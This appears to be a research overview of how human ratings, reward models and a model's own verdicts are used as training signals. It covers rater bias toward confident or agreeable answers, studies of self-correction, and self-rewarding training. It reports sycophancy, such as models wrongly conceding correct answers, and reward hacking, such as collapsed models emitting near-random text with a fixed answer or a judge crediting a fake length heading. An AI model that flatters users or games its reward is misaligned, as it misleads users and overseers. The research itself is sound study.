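Assertiveness matters for RLHF only if it affects the overall ratings that a reward model learns from, and it probably does. It correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. This does not prove that raters reward assertiveness, since better responses may also sound more assertive. But Hosking and colleagues had some crowdworkers mark errors in 900 responses and others rate the responses' overall quality, then estimated how much each type of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it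 most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it much less. A confident response with a factual error could therefore be rated higher than a correct but hesitant one.

There is only preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than the other models in the study at the same rated quality. But the study compared only a few models, and they differ in many other ways.

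The evidence on fluency is weaker still. Complex language correlated with quality ratings at 0.53, but it did not significantly change how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported. Grammar and spelling mistakes appeared in fewer than 1% of responses, too few to measure their effect.

Raters are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content received ratings across the entire scale in PRISM, a collection of human ratings. Collecting more ratings would average out this inconsistency if it is random, but would not remove a shared preference for confident answers.

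### Agreement with the user

Raters may also prefer responses that agree with them. Researchers call the resulting behaviour in models sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A statistical model then used these features to predict which response the crowdworkers had chosen.

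Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. However, people also tended to prefer truthful responses, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Optimising responses against the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others.

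Sycophancy can undermine correct reasoning. In the same study, five AI assistants answered factual and mathematical questions and were then challenged with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, suggesting an incorrect answer lowered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%. These are old models, and the tests do not isolate human feedback as the cause.

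More recent work suggests that human preferences explain less of this than it first seemed. Agreeing with a user is a fault only if the user is wrong, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge both how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. It covered the HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment datasets, the last of which collected preferences from people in five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

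| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, people favoured agreement much more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid. Much of the apparent preference for flattery may have been a preference for correct answers. Chatbot Arena shows the opposite pattern, so a developer's choice of raters and instructions makes a large difference.

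Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that even when most of the agreement in training data is deserved, a model could learn from it to associate agreement in general with reward. They also found a larger source of sycophancy outside training. Putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### Sound reasoning and coherent reasoning

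Even if raters judged perfectly, a reward model trained on their judgments might learn to reward orderly steps and consistent numbers without learning to check whether the steps answer the question.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested how reward models' scores changed when their input was altered. Deleting the question generally changed the scores less than deleting part of the solution or changing the numbers in the question. In another test, a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions to each problem. Average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks was 64.4% with no reward model, 66.5% with one, and 66.1% with one that never received the question. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore remained without the question.

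A reward model that isn't shown the question could still detect the error in "9 × 5 = 50" in the pens problem, but not the unjustified subtraction of 10.

Pairing a solution with the wrong question changed its score, so the reward models in this study did not ignore the question entirely. Solutions often restate the parts of the question that they use, which may be why deleting the question had so little effect. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and had learned to predict whether mathematical solutions are correct, not which responses people prefer.

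Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, studied models that pick the preferred response and explain why. They split human experts' reasons into separate points, then measured what share of these points appeared among each model's five main reasons. The best of 19 models matched only about 40%. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller version o3-mini picked the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's reasons included almost 50% fewer of the experts' points.

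In one of their examples, the task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters. Both o3 and o3-mini picked the right response, but o3 checked the lengths, while o3-mini gave credit for a heading that read "Under 100 Characters". A model trained against a judge like o3-mini could learn to add the heading and ignore the limit.

Wang and colleagues then trained a judge with the reward

R = R_rationale × R_outcome

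where R_outcome is 1 if the verdict matches the human one and 0 otherwise, and R_rationale measures how well the reasons match the experts'. A correct verdict with no matching reasons earns nothing. The resulting judge scored 82% on JudgeBench, a test of AI judges, which was 7 points more than training on verdicts alone achieved. Its reasons also matched the experts' more often, at 37% compared with 25%. This makes a judge's reasons more like those of human experts, which helps only with errors that the experts noticed. A low match does not prove that a judge reasoned badly either, since it may have found valid reasons that the experts left out.

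### Giving raters help

AI could help raters find errors that they would otherwise miss for lack of time or knowledge. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes models that review code and attach comments to lines that may contain a problem. To test these critics on known mistakes, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then ranked critiques of the altered code. The paper reports that critics help to catch bugs. But the contractors also had to record "hallucinated bugs", problems that a critic reports but that do not exist. A rater who trusts such a comment might reject correct code.

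Other kinds of help can make raters worse at catching errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions about topics such as factual accuracy, deception and unsafe plans. Committees of three raters answered each question by plurality vote, either unaided or with one of two kinds of help. In one, Claude Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller tasks and filled in the answers it was confident about.

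Without help, the committees were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. With Sonnet's suggestions, this fell to 20.6%. Gemini's help similarly lowered accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong, from 36.2% to 21.8%.

The overall averages do not show this. Committee accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, and its suggestions raised the committees' accuracy on those by 7.3 points, which added about 4.8 points to the overall average. The drop on the questions it got wrong subtracted about 5.6. A developer who checked only the average would see almost no change, even though the committees corrected far fewer of Sonnet's mistakes. A reward model trained on those verdicts would learn more of the same mistakes.

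The researchers describe these comparisons as observational, so the help may not have caused the drop. "Wrong" also refers to each model's own answer in a separate test, which was not always what the raters saw. Most importantly for the case for critics, both kinds of help offered answers, which raters tended to accept, and neither pointed out possible errors. On a lie-detection dataset, when Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong but another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time.

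Several other studies suggest that assistance does little to help people catch errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told evaluators that a model was usually but not always right, and found no overall advantage from the simple forms of assistance they tried. In *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, an AI's suggestions raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on questions where the AI had low confidence, mainly because people adopted its correct suggestions rather than because they overrode its wrong ones.

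Asking people to try harder may not be enough either. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who reviewed suggested labels had a weak tendency to report too few errors, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced defects without any visible failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

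The kind of help raters get may therefore matter more than the amount. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence without the model's verdict. A critic that marks a suspicious line is closer to that approach than a list of suggested answers, because the rater still has to decide whether the line is wrong.

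### Errors that raters can see

Human feedback works better when the fault is visible in the response. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters a response that a model had written for a completely different prompt, the raters scored it below the response beside it more than 97% of the time. Raters also agreed closely on whether a response refused a request (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but less on whether it contained factual errors (0.64). RLHF should therefore be good at teaching a model to do what the user asked without needless refusals. Llama 2 13B, the model with extensive preference training, appeared to follow instructions about style better than the others.

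The same holds for reasoning errors when the verifier has the information it needs to find them. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment, a reward model trained on general human preferences raised reading accuracy by 23 points once it received the passage. Having people judge individual steps instead of whole solutions can also expose errors.

People also catch errors that another AI model would miss. Shi and colleagues found that human and model errors correlated at 0.41, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini. Unaided human judgement therefore added more new information than a second model, even though the human committees were slightly less accurate than Sonnet.

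Teaching a model to avoid visible errors does not necessarily make it more accurate. Raters in Wen and colleagues' programming task often began by looking for code that could read past the end of a list. After training, the model made fewer of these mistakes, but the share of correct programs barely changed.

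## Whether a model can find and fix its own mistakes when asked

A developer can ask a model to review its own answer instead of hiring raters. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model revises its answer without new outside information. Prompting a model to correct itself involves no training, so it is a fairly direct test of whether the model's judgement of its own reasoning is good enough to serve as a reward.

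Self-correction takes several abilities, and each can fail separately. In the pens problem, Attempt C computes 9 × 5 as 50 and ends with 45 pens. To correct it, a model must detect that the answer is wrong, locate the mistake in the first line, and repair it by working out 45 − 5 = 40. A model that detects the error but doesn't locate it may change the wrong line. If the model mistakenly detects an error in correct work, it may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

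### Why checking might be easier than solving

The usual case for self-verification is that checking an answer takes less work than finding one. Checking a completed sudoku for repeated digits, for example, is much quicker than filling in the grid. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three versions of this idea. Sudoku illustrates the computational version. The factual version is like recognising a name on a list, which is easier than recalling it. The aesthetic version concerns taste, where a reader can recognise great prose without being able to write it.

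Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains from checking. They call the result the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the verifier keeps − accuracy of all the answers

In their experiments, a model wrote 128 answers to each question and then scored each one. The researchers discarded the low-scoring answers and measured the gap between the accuracy of the rest and the original accuracy. In the earlier example of a filter that raised the share of correct attempts from 40% to 80%, the gap is 40 points. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, so the researchers also divided the gap by the room for improvement, which in the example gives 40/60, or 67%. The gap measures only detection, because the model scores finished answers and does not repair them.

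On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models had no gap under almost every checking method, even though they solved some of the problems. Larger models had a positive gap if they explained their verdict before giving a score, and the gap relative to the room for improvement grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining. Different ways of asking for a verdict also caught different mistakes. For the largest Qwen-2 model, three methods produced gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points when used separately and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three.

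A model may gain nothing from checking its own answers, even on a task that is easy to check in principle. On small 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2 was right only 8.8% of the time, and filtering its answers added 17 points. Versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that most models have seen mathematical checking in their training data but not sudoku checking, and that smaller models can't work out how to check sudoku for themselves.

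The gap also nearly disappeared on trivia questions, staying below 1 point at every model size, although the largest model answered 41% of the questions correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact has no calculation to redo, so rechecking its answer helps little.

Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, but this gap usually closed with enough further exposure. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which differ in how often people write about them. The researchers supplied the wrong answers in these tests. A model's own wrong answers are probably harder for it to reject, which may be why Song and colleagues found almost no gap.

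The same experiments showed one way factual checks can fail. After the researchers retrained the models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one, so a self-check would accept both.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubt that the general argument that checking is easier than solving applies to language models. If a model does both by retrieving something similar from its training data, the difficulty of each task for an ideal algorithm may not matter. They tested GPT-4 on three kinds of problem whose solutions a program can check: combining four numbers to make 24, colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, and planning how to rearrange blocks. When GPT-4 checked its own solutions, repeated revision made its results worse on most of the tasks, largely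 because it rejected many valid solutions.

Results improved substantially when a correct program checked the answers. But most of the improvement remained when the researchers removed the feedback and repeated the original question until the program accepted an answer. The gains therefore came mainly from extra attempts and a reliable way to know when to stop, and much less from fixing particular mistakes.

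### When revision raises accuracy

Whether revision helps depends on the recovery rate (wrong answers repaired), the harm rate (right answers spoiled) and how often the model was right to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the relationship:

change in accuracy = (1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harm rate

Suppose a model asked to review its answers corrects 30% of the wrong ones (the recovery rate) and spoils 5% of the right ones (the harm rate). If its initial accuracy is 50%, it gains 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 5 = 12.5 points. If its initial accuracy is 90%, it loses 1.5 points, because 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 5 = −1.5. The break-even accuracy is the recovery rate divided by the sum of the two rates, or about 86%. Above that, revision lowers accuracy even though the model is six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil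 a right one.

Llama-3.1-70B's results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, were close to this example. Its initial accuracy was 89%, and revision corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers but made 5.4% of its right answers wrong. There were 122 corrections and 159 new mistakes, so accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

A model could do better by revising only the answers it is unsure about. Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right and flags 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones for revision. If revision corrects 30% of the flagged wrong answers and spoils 5% of the flagged right ones, the model gains 0.1 × 0.6 × 30 = 1.8 points and loses 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.9 points, so its accuracy rises by 0.9 points. At these revision rates, flagging raises accuracy only if the model is more than 1.5 times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one.

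Zhang tested a separate program, called a gate, that used features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence, to decide whether to request a revision. On BoolQ, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but using the gate raised it to 86.0%. On a test of causal reasoning, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the gate prevented the entire gain. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory because the surviving records don't show that every gate was tested on separate data. Gates also need correct answers to learn from, so their successes don't show that a model can identify its own mistakes unaided.

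### The early evidence

By 2023, several research groups had reported that models could improve their answers by criticising and revising them. Huang and colleagues then found that, without outside feedback, revision tended to make answers to reasoning tasks worse. Some of the earlier gains had depended on an answer key. If a researcher uses a key to select only the wrong answers for revision, no right answers can be made wrong, so the harm rate is zero. The model at 90% in the example above would then gain 3 points instead of losing 1.5.

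Tyen and colleagues tested separately whether models could find mistakes in reasoning and whether they could fix them. The models were poor at finding mistakes but could correct them when told where the mistakes were, which suggests that the main obstacle was locating the error.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found no reliable evidence that prompting alone enables models to correct themselves in general tasks. It identified the model's feedback on its own answer as the bottleneck. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers split into parts that the model can check separately. The survey also criticised studies that started from weak prompts, because revision may then fix only mistakes that a better first prompt would have prevented.

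### Large gains on logic puzzles, mixed results elsewhere

Newer models do much better on the kind of puzzle that GPT-4 failed at. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues gave five models SAT problems, which require setting each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that every clause holds. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. All five models improved after reviewing their answers. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%.

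The gains were smaller and less consistent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The paper gives the share of all answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, from which the recovery and harm rates follow. For Claude Haiku 4.5 they are:

| Task | Accuracy before and after | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
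|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| BBEH, open answers | 28.8% → 31.9% | 14% | 24% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% → 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |

After revision, Haiku was right on only 23% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions it had first answered correctly and on 12% of the others. Accuracy still rose because so few of the first answers were right. Whether the second answer was right depended little on whether the first was, which looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes. With 200 questions, the gain was too small to be statistically significant.

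Stav and colleagues tested whether ease of checking explains the differences by having two language models rate how easy it is to check answers to each of the 23 tasks in BBEH. The ratings correlated at 0.65 with the average gain from revision. Scores fell by 4.3 points on film recommendations, which have no clear test of correctness. But ease of checking does not fully explain the differences, since logic-grid puzzles gained the most, at 16.2 points, despite a below-average rating, and a bracket-matching task had the highest rating but gained only 3.1 points.

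Part of the SAT gain may come from the prompt. The review prompt told models to check the clauses one by one, while the original prompt only asked for an assignment that satisfied them all. The study also didn't compare revision with sampling more answers, so it doesn't show that reviewing an answer is the best use of the extra computation. Still, Haiku didn't change any of its correct SAT solutions to incorrect ones, whereas GPT-4 had often rejected valid solutions to comparable puzzles.

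Zhang's results cover more models but fewer kinds of task. Across 29 open models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K (school-level word problems), and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim).

The count makes revision on BoolQ look worse than it was, since 12 of the 20 losses were smaller than one percentage point. The largest loss was Devstral 2's, from 91.4% to 30.5%. Guessing would score far higher than that on yes-or-no questions, so the cause may well have been unreadable answers, which count as wrong.

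The gains on GSM8K also need careful interpretation. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% by correcting 35.0% of its wrong answers while changing 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. At the same rates, a model that started at 90% would lose almost 14 points. The survey's warning about weak starting points applies here too, because many of the first answers in this test were surprisingly poor for such easy problems. Even Llama-3.1-70B initially got only 35.5% right.

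The wording of the request also affects the result. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for reviewing the same BoolQ answers. Average accuracy fell with all five, but least with a neutral request to double-check. Instructions that pushed models to change their answers made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

### When repaired formatting looks like better reasoning

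Some apparent self-correction involves no change of answer. Suppose a model reaches the correct option, B, in its reasoning but runs out of tokens before writing "Answer: B". A scoring program finds no answer and marks the attempt wrong. If the model then writes "B" when asked to review its work, the program counts this as a corrected error, although the model had already reached B the first time.

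To measure this effect, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, split the change in accuracy into parts:

change in accuracy = content change + answers gained through formatting − answers lost through formatting

The content change is the net gain in correct answers on questions where the program could read both the first answer and the revision. Formatting gains are correct revisions of first answers the program couldn't read, and formatting losses are correct first answers whose revisions it couldn't read.

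Qwen3.5-9B appeared to gain 14.5 points from revision on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but changes in content accounted for only 0.8 points. Some of the formatting gain could also be genuine correction, because an unreadable first answer might have been wrong. To check this, the researchers kept the model's reasoning from before and after revision and made the model end each version with a single valid letter. The gain was then 5.3 points, which suggests that most of the original 14.5 came from formatting.

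The same test gave similar results for other models and tasks. Where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, the test removed a median of 71% of the difference between the apparent gain and the content change. The rest of that difference is hard to interpret because asking for a letter gives the model another chance to answer.

Formatting can also make revision look more harmful than it is. Qwen3.5-2B lost 21.3 points on GSM8K with prompts that often led it to run out of tokens during its review, but only 1.7 points with better prompts and more tokens. Some other negative results may be exaggerated for the same reason, although this does not establish that formatting caused the failures Huang and colleagues observed.

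When Chen and colleagues disregarded formatting, models with 4 to 12 billion parameters rarely changed their answers, and on most tasks changed fewer than 1% of them. This fits the finding in *ReasoningFlow* that reasoning models mostly restate their answer when they re-check a whole solution. Models with 0.8 or 2 billion parameters changed 4% to 20% of their answers, which usually lowered their accuracy. Short trivia questions were an exception, with small but real gains for the two mid-sized Qwen models.

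The researchers also ran five tests on two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Apparent gains reached 27.5 points, but the content change was zero in every test. Many of the first answers were unreadable, so these tests are weaker evidence than the main experiments. They don't contradict the SAT results, because none of the tasks included a list of conditions for the model to check one at a time.

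### Errors that models correct only in other people's text

A model may leave an error alone because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't apply what it knows to its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by planting the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user's message contained a wrong statement such as "The answer is 3" after the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" In the other, the statement appeared at the start of the model's own response, and the model continued from there. The measure is:

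blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. The mistakes ranged from trivial arithmetic to faulty steps in longer solutions.

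Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The models therefore had the knowledge to correct most of these planted errors but tended to continue as if the text were right. Tsui attributes this tendency to training data, since common collections of example responses contain almost no self-corrections.

Tsui also tested natural errors, taking mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected and presenting them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, as premise 2 of the argument against self-verification would predict. The large blind spot for planted errors is therefore weak evidence of how many real mistakes a better prompt would fix.

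The benchmark also has an error in every item, so it measures how often models fix mistakes but not how often they abandon correct answers. A model that writes "Wait" after a correct answer might change it to a wrong one.

### Failing to use correct feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can correct their mistakes when accurate outside feedback detects and locates the errors for them. The models had up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong attempt, GPT-4.1 mini explained what had gone wrong. It had access to the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, but a filter removed the final answer from its feedback.

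Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four attempts, then levelled off below the level the researchers estimated the models could reach if they used all the feedback. Even the best models stopped 15 to 25 points short on AIME competition problems and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Some of the feedback was wrong or unclear, but most of the remaining errors came from models failing to act on clear and accurate feedback.

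Detailed feedback did help. Llama 4 Maverick reached 96.5% on GPQA with explanations, compared with 85.9% when it learned only that its answer was wrong. On other multiple-choice tests, a model could eventually find the right answer by never repeating a rejected option, but models often returned to the same one or two options. Jiang and colleagues ruled out overconfidence and familiarity with the subject as causes. Discouraging repeated answers improved the results, but models still failed to correct some of their mistakes.

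*Illusions of reflection* describes similar repetition on a more open-ended task. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions for a psychological test. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy an existing test question. A panel of three language models passed only 59 of the 256 initial questions.

The models were then told which questions had failed, explained the failures, and tried again. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%. But of 120 failures that the researchers sorted by type, 97 were followed by another failure of the same type. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that the gains came largely from the chance of producing a valid question on another try. Only failed questions went back for revision, so the models also could not make a valid one worse. There is some uncertainty in the pass rates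 because the judging panel agreed only moderately with human reviewers.

In both of those studies, a language model wrote or judged at least some of the feedback. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed that source of error by using programs that reported every remaining fault. The researchers gave 19 models writing tasks with strict rules, such as an exact word count or a required word in a certain position, and allowed eight revisions. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%.

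Differences in the first draft did not explain this range. When several models revised the same drafts to a required length, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often than the others. One Qwen3 model typically left the word count unchanged whether the program asked it to remove 10 words or add 20. In failed attempts, models often returned to an earlier draft word for word. Removing the earlier conversation changed how often models stopped repeating drafts, but did not reliably help them finish the task.

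Using exact feedback on simple rules is nearly a solved problem for the strongest current models. Feedback on a faulty argument is harder to use because the model has to rebuild whatever depended on the mistake, and word-count tasks don't test that ability.

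## Training on the model's own verdict on whole solutions

A model asked to review its own answers catches some mistakes but misses many. Developers have still used such judgements as a training reward, mainly because this requires only the questions and no reference answers.

### Rewards that need no answer key

The most studied of these rewards is the majority vote. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model write 32 solutions to each problem. A program extracted the final answers, and the most frequent one took the place of the missing reference:

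r(y) = 1 if the answer in y is the most frequent answer, and 0 otherwise

The rest of training works as in RLVR. A model's most frequent answer tends to be right more often than a single attempt, and the method relies on this.

Suppose a model attempts the pens problem eight times and answers 45 five times and 40 three times. The vote picks 45, but the correct answer is 40. GRPO then gives each of the five wrong attempts an advantage of +0.77 and each of the three right ones −1.29, so this problem pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

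Confidence rewards use the model's token probabilities instead of its answers. One version, called self-certainty, is

r(y) = (1/T) · Σ KL(U ‖ π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

where T is the number of tokens in the response, the sum runs over those tokens, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The reward is high when the model strongly prefers a few tokens at each point. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, a 90–10 split would score 0.51 and a 60–40 split 0.02. A confident "9 × 5 = 50" scores as well as an equally confident "9 × 5 = 45".

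A model can also act as its own judge. The simplest procedure asks it whether a solution is correct and pays 1 for "yes". Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, use a more detailed procedure for prompts with several requirements. A separate model turns each prompt into a checklist. The model in training writes a response, then gives several yes-or-no verdicts on each item, and an item passes if the share of "yes" verdicts reaches a threshold. In its simplest form the reward is

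r(y) = items passed / items on the checklist

A response that the model judges to meet two of three requirements therefore earns 2/3.

### Gains followed by collapse

These rewards often work well at first. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, with majority vote as the reward, and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. Peak accuracy was about double the starting level. On two of the training sets, training with majority vote worked about as well as training with an answer key.

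On the third set, DAPO, which contains about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy rose as quickly as it did with an answer key, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then fell sharply. The model's reward jumped as its accuracy fell. The researchers found that its outputs had become nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the maximum reward because the model's attempts at a problem always agree. Training on the easier MATH problems led to a similar decline after more than two passes through the data.

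*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how common this is, using Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Most combinations of model and subject failed under prolonged training. Training on majority votes gave lasting gains only to a Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining, while some other models improved briefly and then collapsed. Training on self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

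One of the collapsed models, Qwen2.5-3B, correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both attempts earned full reward because all the model's other attempts had answered 0 too. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports a final answer of 0 after correct steps. The working in these attempts is mostly sound and the answer is wrong, which is the reverse of Attempt B in the pens problem.

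He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared majority voting with four confidence rewards on one small Qwen model. All five eventually lowered accuracy, with majority voting and self-certainty doing so most slowly. A reward equal to the probability of the whole response made the responses too short, because every extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. If each token had a probability of 0.9, the reward would be 0.35 for ten tokens and 0.00003 for a hundred. Rewards based on average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, led the model to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. The researchers tuned the training settings extensively, but even the most stable combination only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps.

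Models differ widely in how long they can train this way before collapsing. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps before their rewards almost never matched those of an answer key. The models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with an answer key. Llama 3.2 3B had failed with majority voting, but Rahman and colleagues got it to benefit from the method by training it beforehand on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked examples of reasoning. Worked examples alone gave smaller gains.

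### Sharpening, and what it leaves unexplained

He and colleagues explain the early gains and the later losses by what they call sharpening. For a single problem, let p be the probability that the model gives its most frequent answer. If training continued to its optimum with the vote held fixed, p would become

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of the divergence penalty. In the pens example, p starts at 62.5%. With β at 1, three rounds of this would raise it to 82%, 92% and 97%. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result: the probability of the most likely answer converges to 1, even if the answer is wrong. Real updates move only part of the way to the optimum, and He and colleagues' proof assumes that the most frequent answer never changes.

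Results from training on single problems mostly fit this account. He et al. trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether it was right or wrong. In the other three, the answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

Sharpening can't be the whole explanation, though. If the model's answers to each problem sharpened separately, it would end up about as accurate as its initial majority vote, which is usually better than a single attempt, and it would not start answering 0 to everything. In *Co-rewarding*, accuracy under majority voting fell to nearly zero, so some effect must spread from problem to problem.

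Training on some problems can also improve a model's answers to others. When He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of six problems for which the reward mostly favoured wrong attempts, its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. This is only suggestive, because the researchers chose the two test problems, and the model had also learned to answer both correctly when trained on them directly. In a larger test, the model's accuracy on two sets of competition problems still rose after it trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong. The model was a Qwen model, and these can improve even with random rewards, so it may not have learned anything useful about mathematics from the wrong labels.

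### Ways to delay or prevent collapse

Stopping early works if the developer has some reference answers. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, and that holding out 1% of the DAPO problems with their answers was enough to find that step. They also delayed the collapse by training on the easiest third of the problems. This worked even when they chose the problems by how strongly the model's attempts agreed, which doesn't require an answer key.

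Small training sets appear to be safe too. In He and colleagues' experiments, runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with few problems, the model soon gives the same answer to each problem on every attempt, so the advantages become zero and learning stops. With a large set, they suggest, new problems keep arriving on which the attempts disagree, and the model can get more reward by giving one answer to all of them. However, a small set limits what the model can learn, and any wrong majority answers in it remain wrong.

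In *Co-rewarding*, the model answers both the original question and a rephrased version, and the votes on each version supply labels for the other. Training was more stable this way than with voting on the original questions, the rephrased questions or both sets combined, so the benefit did not come from the extra data alone.

Another option is to take the vote once, before training, and keep those labels fixed, so the model can't change them by making its answers more uniform. Shafayat and colleagues found that this made training much more stable, with accuracy comparable to updating the labels at every step.

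### A judge that accepts everything

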